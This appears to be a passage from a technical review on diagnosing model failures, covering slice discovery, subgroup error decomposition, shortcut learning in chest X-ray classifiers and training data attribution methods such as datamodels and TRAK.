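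Eyuboglu and colleagues measured precision, the share of a slice's ten most typical cases that belonged to the planted group. On photos, precision was nearly 15 percentage points lower when they replaced CLIP's representations with the failing classifier's own. The difference was much smaller for correlations, which makes sense because a classifier that relies on an attribute has to represent it. But a classifier that has seen few night-time photos has little reason to learn what distinguishes them. If that is the explanation, a model's own representations are least useful for finding the groups that its training data lacked.

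Several other algorithms nevertheless use the failing model's representations. Sohoni and colleagues' algorithm, GEORGE, clusters each class separately. They noticed that ordinary clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and then discards the spurious ones. *The Spotlight* (2021) describes a search for regions with high average loss. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which compresses each representation to two numbers and adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third.

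| Algorithm | Source of representation | Reduction | Use of errors | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Failing model | A few dimensions, keeping similar cases close together | Compares clusters within each class | Many small clusters, then filtering |
| Spotlight | Failing model | None | Maximises average loss | One round region at a time |
| Domino | CLIP or a similar model | 128 dimensions | Fits labels and predictions | 25 Gaussian slices |
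| PlaneSpot | Failing model | Two dimensions | Adds the model's confidence | Gaussian slices, with the number chosen automatically |

Some of these choices make rare groups harder to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Spotlight with its recommended minimum region size, 2% of the validation data, which excludes very small groups. PlaneSpot ranks clusters by the error rate multiplied by the number of errors, so a cluster of 100 cases with 40 errors (a score of 16) ranks above a cluster of ten cases that are all wrong (a score of 10). A group that is rare in the training data is often rare in the test data too, so the clusters that most need attention may rank low.

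GEORGE has the advantage of also assigning the training examples to clusters, so a developer who suspects a gap can count the examples in each cluster and see whether the failing group is underrepresented. These counts would not show that more examples would help.

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot, Spotlight and Domino on simple synthetic images, where they knew every group on which the model failed. PlaneSpot found 88% of the groups, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. On real photos, the rates fell to 48%, 14% and 38%, even with a more lenient standard for success. All three methods did worse when a model had several failing groups. On photos, they were also worse at finding narrow groups, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as zebras.

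Plumb and colleagues created these failures by mislabelling every training image of a certain kind, because this was the most reliable way to make a model fail. The models had therefore seen those kinds of images, but with the wrong labels. The experiment is a good test of whether an algorithm can find a failing group, but it provides no evidence that the groups an algorithm finds are missing from the training data.

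Selecting cases by their errors can also exaggerate a failure. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model is 90% accurate on photos of zebras with people, and an algorithm returns only the 10% that it got wrong. A developer who sees only these photos might conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. Testing the model on new photos of zebras with people would correct the mistake. *The Spotlight* also acknowledges that its method can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none, so finding no failing slices is not reassuring.

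### Separating misread concepts from rare combinations

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, whose representations are understandable by design. The model first predicts whether each concept on a list, such as "lake background" or "black bill", is present in an image. It then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A developer can therefore see which of the two stages caused a wrong answer.

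CB-SLICE starts from the validation cases that the model got wrong. It first selects the concepts most likely to have affected the errors. For each concept, it calculates

(1 − p) · D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + p · D(ŷ₁, ŷ),

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the model's original set of label probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the label probabilities after setting the concept to absent or present. D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The score is high if the concept strongly affects the answer and the model is unsure whether it is present, so a concept that the model gets wrong with great confidence can score low. Konforti and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class.

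The second step uses a Gaussian mixture to cluster the errors by the model's confidence in the selected concepts. Training also rewards clusters that predict both the true concepts and the model's predictions of them. This encourages each cluster to contain cases where the model made the same mistake about the same concepts.

In the third step, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures how much this alters the probability that a case belongs to its slice. The slice's description lists the concepts with the largest effect and whether the model predicted them correctly. Finally, CB-SLICE ranks slices higher if their cases received the same wrong label and have similar representations, and it penalizes very small slices.

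Konforti and colleagues illustrate the two stages of failure with a model that adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. In one slice, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2, so it answered 5 instead of 6. The error was in the concept, since the model added the digits it had read correctly. The training data might have had too few examples of that handwriting, but the 3s might also be ambiguous, and the slice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

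In another slice, the model correctly recognised a 2 on each side but answered 5 instead of 4. The training set had 25 images of two 2s, compared with 250 of nearly every other pair, and the model got every image of two 2s in the validation set wrong. The combination was rare, although the digit 2 was common in other pairs. This signal is much closer to evidence of a gap than an ordinary cluster of errors is, because it rules out a failure to recognise what was in the image.

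Problems other than a simple shortage can produce the same signal. Konforti and colleagues also coloured 90% of the images of two 1s red, which gave the model a shortcut. It recognised the digits in the uncoloured images but got the sum wrong. A developer who counted pairs of 1s would find the usual 250 and see no shortage unless they also counted by colour, which would show that 225 were red. Wrong labels for a combination, or a relevant concept missing from the list, could presumably produce the same pattern.

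On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CB-SLICE found a slice of blond men without big noses whom the model misclassified as women. About 1.5% of the men had this combination, compared with about 22% of the women. Because the dataset records every concept, Konforti and colleagues could check the shortage by counting. They did not add examples and retrain the model, so it is plausible but untested that the shortage caused the errors.

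CB-SLICE was usually more precise than the other algorithms in Konforti and colleagues' tests. For one model trained on the Waterbirds data, 83% of the most typical cases in its matching slices came from the planted groups, compared with 62% for Domino. But CB-SLICE had an advantage because it clusters only errors. The paper's figures imply that about half of that model's errors came from the two planted groups, which made up only 5% of the validation data. The concept lists also included the attributes that defined the planted groups, such as the background behind each bird, but somebody investigating an unfamiliar failure may not have recorded the concept that matters.

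### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tests slice discovery on a medical dataset where nobody had planted the failures. The dataset, CheXpertPlus, contains 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient and image records. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the X-rays to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They then used a simplified version of Domino to sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups, a number they fixed in advance. The algorithm used CLIP's representations and the classifier's predictions but not the correct labels, so a hospital could use it on new, unlabelled X-rays.

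Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, but only from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by the records, such as women, patients over 60 or X-rays taken from the side. Bissoto and colleagues reasonably conclude that the usual comparisons by sex, age and race can miss important failures.

However, much of the difference comes from the group with an accuracy of 0.61. The classifier called nearly every image in this group positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. About 61% of the patients had enlarged hearts, which is why the accuracy was 0.61. The predictions were an input to the clustering, so the algorithm could form this group largely from them. The next-lowest accuracy was 0.76, not far below the 0.80 for the worst group in the records.

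Bissoto and colleagues compared the records for each group with those for all other images to find out what the images in each group had in common. The strongest associations were with how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side. Other groups had many patients with support devices, a category that includes the chest drains behind the pneumothorax disparity. Many patients in the group where the classifier's accuracy was 0.76 had pacemakers. In a group of mostly men with a high body mass index, the classifier detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. Its accuracy for that group was still 0.89 because few of the patients had the condition.

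Sex and ethnicity had comparatively little influence. For seven of the 15 groups, the records did not fully reveal what the images had in common. Two groups with similar records differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the classifier detected. The algorithm would not explain this difference, but a specialist could examine the images for a reason.

The groups also depended on the outside model that supplied the representations. Bissoto and colleagues repeated the analysis with BiomedCLIP, which had learned from biomedical images and text. The differences in accuracy were similar, but four of the 15 groups were now associated with lung disease, compared with none before. They also found a group of older patients but no longer found an association with body mass index. A developer looking for patients the classifier served badly would therefore find different groups with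 each model, and both sets could be useful.

None of this measures the training data, since Bissoto and colleagues report how many test images fell into each group but not how many training images did. Their results also include a case where the classifier was slightly less accurate on the more common kind of image. The test set had 16,032 X-rays in which the beam passed from the patient's front to back, which makes the heart look larger, and 2,960 taken from back to front. The split was presumably similar in the training data. Accuracy was 0.87 on the front-to-back images and 0.89 on the back-to-front ones, probably because the latter show the size of the heart more reliably.

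Bissoto and colleagues used one group, the images with pacemakers, when they retrained the model. The training method minimises the error of the worst-performing group, and the pacemaker group was one of those it covered. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients with and without the disease, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so chance could explain the increase. The experiment added no new images, so it does not show whether more X-rays of pacemakers would have helped.

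### Weak concepts and thin benchmarks

Language models have no obvious equivalent of an X-ray view or a bird's background, and a single test question can involve dozens of concepts. Sparse autoencoders can help list these concepts. The encoder turns a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. The decoder approximates the original activations by adding up one fixed direction per active feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, which tends to produce features that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Another language model can then label each feature using the texts in which that feature is most active.

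Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features to divide a model's test results by concept. For each question i, they calculate sᵢ, the average activation of a concept across the question's tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model processes. If mᵢ is the model's mark on the question, from 0 to 1, the score for the concept is

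Σᵢ mᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ.

A model's score for a concept is its average mark, with each question weighted by how strongly it activates the concept. Suppose a model gets two questions right and one wrong, and the concept's activation is 0.1 on each of the first two and 0.8 on the third. The model's unweighted average is 0.67, but its score for the concept is 0.2. Bohacek and colleagues average these scores over several benchmarks, giving each benchmark equal weight.

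They also measure how well a benchmark covers each concept, by dividing the concept's total activation by the average total for all concepts. This separates two problems that an overall score doesn't show. A low score on a well-covered concept suggests that the model is weak on that concept, while low coverage means that the benchmark hardly tests the concept, so any score for it rests on little evidence.

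Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, using ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. The model scored highest on concepts related to programming, handling data and offering help. It scored lowest on concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests, maintaining professional boundaries, dates and durations, palindromes and the addition sign. Researchers had already documented several of these weaknesses, which gives the method some credibility.

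The benchmarks also covered concepts unevenly. English football was among the best-covered concepts, while 314 concepts, including explaining why the assistant needs more information, did not appear at all. A benchmark of social reasoning lacked a concept about how someone should behave. These findings are useful to people who design tests, and they are easier to interpret than the model's scores because they don't depend on why the model got a question wrong.

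The scores for concepts need more caution. A concept may score badly because it occurs in the hardest questions, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. A low score for politely rejecting requests means only that the model did badly on questions that activated that feature. It doesn't mean that the model is bad at rejecting requests, since most of the ten benchmarks test something else. The score for addition is easier to interpret, because the mathematics benchmarks do test addition.

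The list of concepts also depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama with an autoencoder made for another model, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from the same language model. In one setup, only 2% of the features in an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens closely matched features in one trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. Even the autoencoder trained on the least data reconstructed the activations fairly well, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another autoencoder would produce the same features. A broad theme that recurs across autoencoders is therefore better evidence of a weakness than a low score for one feature.

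The score for a concept and its coverage both come from benchmark questions and do not measure the training data. A model can therefore score badly on a concept that was common in training, and a benchmark can omit a concept that the model knows well. The method also relies on features, which require the model to represent a concept at least partly, so it cannot detect a concept that the model lacks entirely. Before treating a low score as evidence of a gap in the training data, a developer would have to search the training text for the concept and then test whether adding more of it helps.

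## The case that underrepresentation is often the wrong diagnosis

A developer who finds that a failing group is rare in the training data still has reason to hesitate before collecting more data on that group. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up about 71% of the data, but the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%. Any large dataset contains many small groups, and some of them will have high error rates for reasons unrelated to their size. A developer who looks for a shortage after every failure will therefore usually find one, even when it didn't cause the failure.

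### Splitting a subgroup's error into three parts

Chen and colleagues make the argument precise with a formula for each of the three parts of error introduced earlier: noise, bias and variance. Write y for the true outcome and y* for the best prediction anybody could make from the available inputs. Write ŷ for the prediction of a model trained on one random training set, and ỹ for the typical prediction, the average of ŷ over many such training sets. With squared error,

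noise = average of (y* − y)²

bias = (y* − ỹ)²

variance = average of (ỹ − ŷ)².

A subgroup's expected error is the sum of the three, averaged over its cases. The difference in error between subgroups 0 and 1 is therefore

(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁).

If 30% of a group of patients with identical records die, the best prediction for each patient is 0.3. The noise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because nothing in the records distinguishes those who will die. If models predict 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.04 and the total error is 0.26. Four times as many records might halve the standard deviation, which would cut the variance to 0.01, but the total error would still be 0.23.

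More records of the same kind cannot reduce the noise, because the noise doesn't depend on the model. They also do little to reduce the bias of a model too simple to express the right rule, since a larger sample only makes it learn the same wrong rule more consistently. But more data can reduce a flexible model's bias, and raising a subgroup's share of the data can reduce a simple model's bias on that subgroup by shifting the learned rule toward one that fits it better.

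For error rates, unlike squared errors, the variance term can be negative. Suppose the typical model gets a case wrong, but 30% of training runs produce a model that gets it right. The expected error on that case is 70%. More data makes the runs agree more, so the error rises towards 100%.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if two subgroups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors on both only if it gets new information or does worse than it could on at least one of them. Petersen and colleagues call the second outcome "leveling down" and consider it especially undesirable in medicine. A developer who mistakes a difference in noise for a shortage of data may collect cases for years, see the error gap persist, and then close it by making the model worse for everyone else.

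### Reading the parts off a learning curve

To estimate how much of an error more data could remove, a developer can train on random subsets of the existing data and plot the error against the number of cases. Here are invented results for two subgroups that end up with the same error:

| Training cases from the subgroup | Error, subgroup A | Error, subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 30.0% | 19.5% |
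| 1,000 | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| 4,000 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Estimated floor | 14.0% | 17.5% |

If the error follows the curve αn⁻ᵝ + δ, each fourfold increase in data removes a fixed fraction of the error above the floor δ. In both columns, the second fall is half the first, so later falls would be a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the last one, which add up to the last fall. Unlimited data would remove another 4 percentage points from A's error but only 0.5 from B's.

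The floor combines noise with any bias that more data cannot remove. To separate them, the developer can repeat the exercise with a more flexible model. Noise is the same for every model, so if B's floor drops to 10%, at least 7.5 points of the old floor were bias. If it doesn't drop, the cause may be noise, or both models may share the same bias.

The floor is hard to estimate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If A's last measurement were 19% instead of 18%, the same calculation would give a floor of 17.2%, and if it were 17%, the floor would be 8.7%. With 1,000 test cases from the subgroup, a one-point error is common. A developer can judge more reliably whether the curve is still falling at the current size than where it will level off.

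Chen and colleagues' own examples gave different results. In one, a model predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. Its squared error was 0.358 for these and 0.224 for the rest. The fitted curves had almost the same floor, about 0.001, which suggested that the difference came from a shortage of data. A floor that low is hard to believe, because it would mean that a review's text determines its rating almost perfectly. But Chen and colleagues also tested the diagnosis directly by keeping the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raising the number for books by women from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men.

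Among the intensive-care patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Larger training sets did not reliably reduce the error, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories, but they did not test whether this would work. The third task was to predict income from census data. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in one type of error by 40%, but the fitted curves implied that some of the gap would remain no matter how much data they added.

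### The sex gap in chest X-rays

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020) provides some of the best-known evidence that underrepresentation harms a subgroup. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained classifiers for 14 chest diseases on data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with images of women making up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training set. They kept the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

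Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training data, models performed significantly worse on it than when the split was equal. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that regulators should recommend balanced datasets. But they also found that doubling either sex's share from half the data to all of it made no significant difference to performance on that sex. The full NIH dataset was 43.5% female, so it was probably close to the point where a larger share of women stops helping. For pneumothorax, Petersen and colleagues point out that the performance gap between men and women was larger with balanced data than with data from women only.

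*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested the anatomical explanation, that breast tissue hides part of the chest, on the NIH data and on CheXpert, another large public collection. Some patients had more than a hundred X-rays, and the software that extracted labels from the radiologists' reports sometimes recorded "no change from previous" as "no finding". To limit both problems, Weng and colleagues used one image per patient and chose one showing disease where they could.

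Weng and colleagues trained models on data with 0, 50 and 100% women. In most combinations of disease and dataset, the models did not consistently do better on whichever sex was in the majority, as they should have if imbalance were the only cause of the differences. For pneumothorax, they did better on men in the NIH data whatever the mix, but better on women in CheXpert. If the cause were purely anatomical, the difference should not reverse between hospitals. It also remained when the researchers cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, which removed the breasts.

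In their most informative experiment, they trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other. Large differences between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of where the training images came from. The cause therefore seemed to be something about the NIH patients or their labels, although the classifiers could have learned to rely on it from either dataset.

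Olesen and colleagues found a candidate by using slice discovery to compare the patients on whom a classifier did best and worst. The slices differed in how many patients had chest drains. They then compared the prevalence of drains by sex, using labels from earlier studies:

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
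| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures can account for the reversal between datasets. A classifier that looked only for drains would have an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of patients with pneumothorax who have a drain and the share of patients without it who have one. In CheXpert, that gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, because drains are more common among men without pneumothorax than among women without it. In the NIH data, drains are more common among men with pneumothorax than among women with it, so the classifier's AUROC would be about 0.03 higher for men if drains were equally common among men and women without the disease. That condition is an assumption, because nobody had labelled drains in those patients.

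The same method revealed a possible shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Olesen and colleagues looked for heart monitor wires in 100 images from each slice. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst slice had wires, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. Wires apparently made the classifier more likely to predict atelectasis.

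### What equalising the drains leaves open

The difference between the sexes was no longer significant once Olesen and colleagues equalised the prevalence of drains in the CheXpert test set (p rose from below 0.001 to above 0.1). The classifiers were unchanged, so this is evidence that the original difference depended on which patients were in the test set.

The test is weaker evidence about the cause, because patients with drains also differ from other patients in their illnesses. Olesen and colleagues found such differences between the best and worst slices and acknowledged them as another possible explanation. Equalising drains may also have equalised some of those illnesses, and separating the two effects would require matching patients on both. The test covered only CheXpert, because the NIH labels were incomplete. Drains are therefore a plausible explanation for the models' worse performance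 on women in the NIH data, which prompted this research, but nobody has tested that explanation there in the same way.

Changing the test set also can't show a developer what to change in the training set, but retraining could. If drains explain the difference, a classifier trained on data where drains are uninformative should give more equal results for men and women, even on the original test set.

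Later work supports parts of the explanation. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the representations of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. On the NIH data, AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, whereas an earlier study of a conventional network had found 0.94 and 0.77. They saw no notable difference between men and women. A classifier that depends less on drains should show a smaller sex gap, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. They also examined five NIH images that another model had labelled as having no drain and found drains in three, so studies that rely on such automatic labels should be treated with caution.

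Some reported differences between groups may be due to chance. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers and found no significant sex difference in AUROC in four of five datasets, including NIH and CheXpert. In the fifth, 8 of 54 classifiers showed one. They warn that a non-significant difference can still be real. When they assigned patients to race groups at random, a common statistical test that treats several X-rays of one patient as independent still found a significant difference in false alarms about half the time. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, provide software for checking whether a difference between subgroups could be due to chance, which is sensible to do before looking for its cause.

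Lotfinia and colleagues found different false alarm rates between race groups. In one hospital, the typical classifier gave 12 more false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays in one group than in another, although it ranked patients about equally well within each. This happens when one group's scores are higher overall but the cut-off for a positive result is the same for everyone. The differences were just as large when the underlying image model was trained on racially balanced data. However, the balanced set was much smaller, and the final classifiers were still trained on unbalanced data, so this is only a partial test of balancing. The researchers suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining, though they did not test whether changing it would help.

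By contrast, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links better performance on men to their larger number in the training data. It reports higher AUROC for men in every dataset tested, including 0.853 against 0.798 in CheXpert. The link is plausible, and Larrazabal and colleagues' results show that large imbalances do matter, but the same pattern could arise if the groups differed in age, label quality or the use of chest drains. Weng and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the training data, and their classifiers performed better on men in the NIH data even after training only on women.

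### Whether a shortcut is itself a gap

Defenders of the gap explanation can reasonably reply that a classifier learns to rely on drains because drains predict pneumothorax in its training data. Adding enough drained patients without the disease and undrained patients with it would remove the correlation that leads the classifier to rely on drains. If adding these patients reduced the errors on such cases, their shortage would meet the causal part of the definition of a training-data gap.

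About half of the patients with pneumothorax in the CheXpert sample had no drain, so a developer who counted them would see no shortage. The classifier relied on drains because they were more common with the disease than without it, and this can happen however many examples of each combination there are. Calling this a gap therefore widens the term to cover unhelpful ratios as well as low counts. The wider definition still excludes errors due to noise, which no mix of the same measurements would fix, but it offers little guidance until somebody has identified the shortcut.

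Once they have, the choice of data to collect changes. Adding randomly chosen women from the same hospitals would not weaken the correlation between drains and pneumothorax. In CheXpert, adding them would slightly strengthen it, because the gap in the share of patients with a drain between those with and without pneumothorax is 35.5 percentage points for women and 27.5 for men.

It would work better to make drains uninformative by adding patients until drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax. Suppose 50% of patients with pneumothorax have drains and 20% of those without it do. For every 100 patients without pneumothorax in the data, the developer could add 60 more who have drains, so that 80 out of 160 have them. Or, for every 100 patients with pneumothorax, the developer could add 150 more who don't have drains, so that 50 out of 250 have them. The second option needs more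 images per existing patient but may need fewer in total, because pneumothorax is rarer. It also adds the patients who matter most in practice, since someone whose pneumothorax hasn't been noticed yet won't have a drain for it.

New images may not be necessary. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had drains and 75% of the patients without it did not. A standard network scored an AUROC of 0.995 on test patients who fitted this pattern and 0.23, far worse than guessing, on those who did not.

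They then adjusted the network's scores without retraining it. If healthy and sick patients are equally common, three-quarters of those with drains have the disease, so a drain raises the odds of disease from 1:1 to 3:1. The idealised correction divides the odds by three for patients with drains and multiplies them by three for patients without. A score of 0.6 for a patient with a drain drops to 0.33, and a score of 0.4 for a patient without one rises to 0.67. Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible version to held-out patients, and AUROC became 0.73 for both kinds of test patient.

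The network must therefore have learned something about what a collapsed lung looks like, but the drains overrode this in its final layer. That counts against the idea that it had seen too few informative cases. The correction requires the hospital to know whether each new patient has a drain, and the test set had only 100 images. An AUROC of 0.73 also leaves plenty of room for improvement. Kina and Petersen did not compare the correction with adding patients who break the pattern to the training data, which might have worked better.

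## The case for trusting only what retraining confirms

Olesen and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers on data in which drains were uninformative, and Chang and colleagues did not add the facts their language model got wrong to its training data. Both diagnoses are plausible, but nobody tested the predictions they imply about a retrained model. On the strictest view, an explanation that blames the training data should be judged only by whether such predictions are correct.

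In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) consider a training data attribution method useful if it can predict how training on a different subset of the data would change a model's output. Researchers often judge methods by looking at the top-ranked examples instead, but two images can look alike even when training on one has little effect on how the model classifies the other.

### Estimating effects from thousands of models

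The most direct way to get such predictions is to train a great many models and look for patterns. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for CIFAR-10, the set of small photos, in four steps:

1. Pick a random half of the 50,000 training images.
2. Train a network on that half and record its margin on each test image. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer.
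3. Repeat with new random halves until there are 300,000 networks.
4. For each test image, fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were in the half.

The fitted regression is called a datamodel. It has one coefficient wᵢ per training image, and its prediction for a subset S is

predicted margin = w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the images i in S.

Each coefficient estimates how much including that image raises or lowers the margin, averaged over random choices of the other images. A regression with 50,000 coefficients can easily fit noise, so Ilyas and colleagues added a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. An unpenalised regression fitted to all 300,000 networks predicted new cases worse than a penalised one fitted to 10,000.

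Each network took 17 seconds to train, and the same networks were used for every test image. On new random halves, the predicted margins correlated at more than 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per half. This figure pools all the test images, so it partly reflects some images being easier than others, but the relationship also held for individual images.

Ilyas and colleagues then removed chosen images instead of random ones, such as those most similar to the test image. They removed between 10 and 1,280 at a time and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96. They also used the coefficients to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks get a test image wrong. For about half of the 300 test images they tried, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer would be enough. Retraining confirmed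 that the gap left by removing the estimated set caused the error for over 90% of the 300.

A datamodel describes a training procedure rather than any single model, so its coefficients will not explain an error that came from randomness in a deployed model's training run.

### Scoring cheaper methods against retrained models

Nobody can train 300,000 copies of a large language model, so researchers need to know how well a scoring method that takes less computation predicts the results of retraining. Park and colleagues measure this with the linear datamodeling score. To compute it for one test case, they train models on random subsets of the training data and add up the method's scores for the examples in each subset. They then use a Spearman correlation to check whether models trained on subsets with higher totals produced higher outputs. This correlation compares only the order of two lists.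 A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

In an invented case with four training examples and subsets of two, Method X gives A, B, C and D scores of 5, 2, 1 and −3. Method Y wrongly swaps the scores of A and B, giving 2, 5, 1 and −3.

| Subset | Total, method X | Total, method Y | Actual margin after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 7 | 3.0 |
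| A, C | 6 | 3 | 3.4 |
| A, D | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| B, C | 3 | 6 | 0.8 |
| B, D | −1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| C, D | −2 | −2 | −0.9 |

If d is the difference between a subset's predicted and actual rank, the correlation for n subsets is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n). Method X has four of the six subsets off by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and its correlation is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. For method Y, Σd² is 14 and the correlation is 0.60. A method can therefore have a correlation of 0.6 while ranking the wrong example as the most important.

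Scores on real networks are lower still. Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, reached about 0.36 on CIFAR-10 with networks from 100 training runs and 0.33 with five. The test is demanding because any random half of the data contains roughly half of the examples that matter, so the outputs to be ranked differ little. TRAK did about as well as datamodels that took over 100 times as much computation, while influence functions and TracIn did much worse. Park and colleagues also compared each method's scores with the datamodel coefficients, using only training images whose coefficient was not zero. The average rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

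TRAK works by treating the network as a logistic regression. Close to the trained parameters, the output changes almost in proportion to any change in the parameters, so each example's gradient can serve as its list of features. Statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random matrix, as TrackStar does, and applies a simplified version of that formula:

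score of training example i = φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ).

φ(z′) and φᵢ are the compressed gradients of the test case and training example i, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's correct label. The last factor is small for examples the model already fits well. TRAK averages the result over several models trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero. For a single model, the formula is close to an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the averaging probably explains part of TRAK's advantage.

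*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these approximations mathematically. Treating the network as linear adds substantial error, although highly influential examples still stand out from those with no influence. Compressing the gradients too far can hide even the influential examples. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many large networks. Errors in the scores matter to anyone who acts on them. The D3M method, for example, uses the scores to choose which training data to remove.

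Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on a language model with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on short texts, each labelled with the facts it stated, then repeated the fine-tuning without some of them. Removing the texts TRAK ranked highest for 50 questions reduced accuracy on those questions by 34%. Removing the texts keyword search ranked highest reduced it by 10%, and removing those labelled as stating the facts reduced it by only 12%. The model may have combined other texts to answer, such as one that places the largest pyramid in Giza and one that places Giza in Egypt. A developer who counts the texts that state a fact may therefore misjudge how well the training data support it.

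In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues use retraining to build the attribution method itself. They train language models on random subsets of the data and record how well each model does on new examples. They then adjust a text-embedding model until its scores rank the subsets in the same order as the measured performance. Measured performance seems a better target than gradient similarity, which Kachler and colleagues chose for their fast method, because a method that imitates gradients also reproduces their errors.

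### Why influence functions miss the effect of removing one example

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects came from a network with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger ones. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed them one at a time, and briefly trained the network further without each. They did this for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a typical loss. These are the rank correlations between the estimated and actual effects:

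| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, typical loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Approximating the inverse Hessian is only one source of error. Basu and colleagues also trained networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, and the correlation still fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the networks from 8 to 50 units. Making these networks deeper also lowered the correlation and made the loss more sharply curved, which would make a straight-line extrapolation less accurate. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 in one tiny network, but for ResNet-18 on the hardest CIFAR-10 image, the correlation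 was higher without it.

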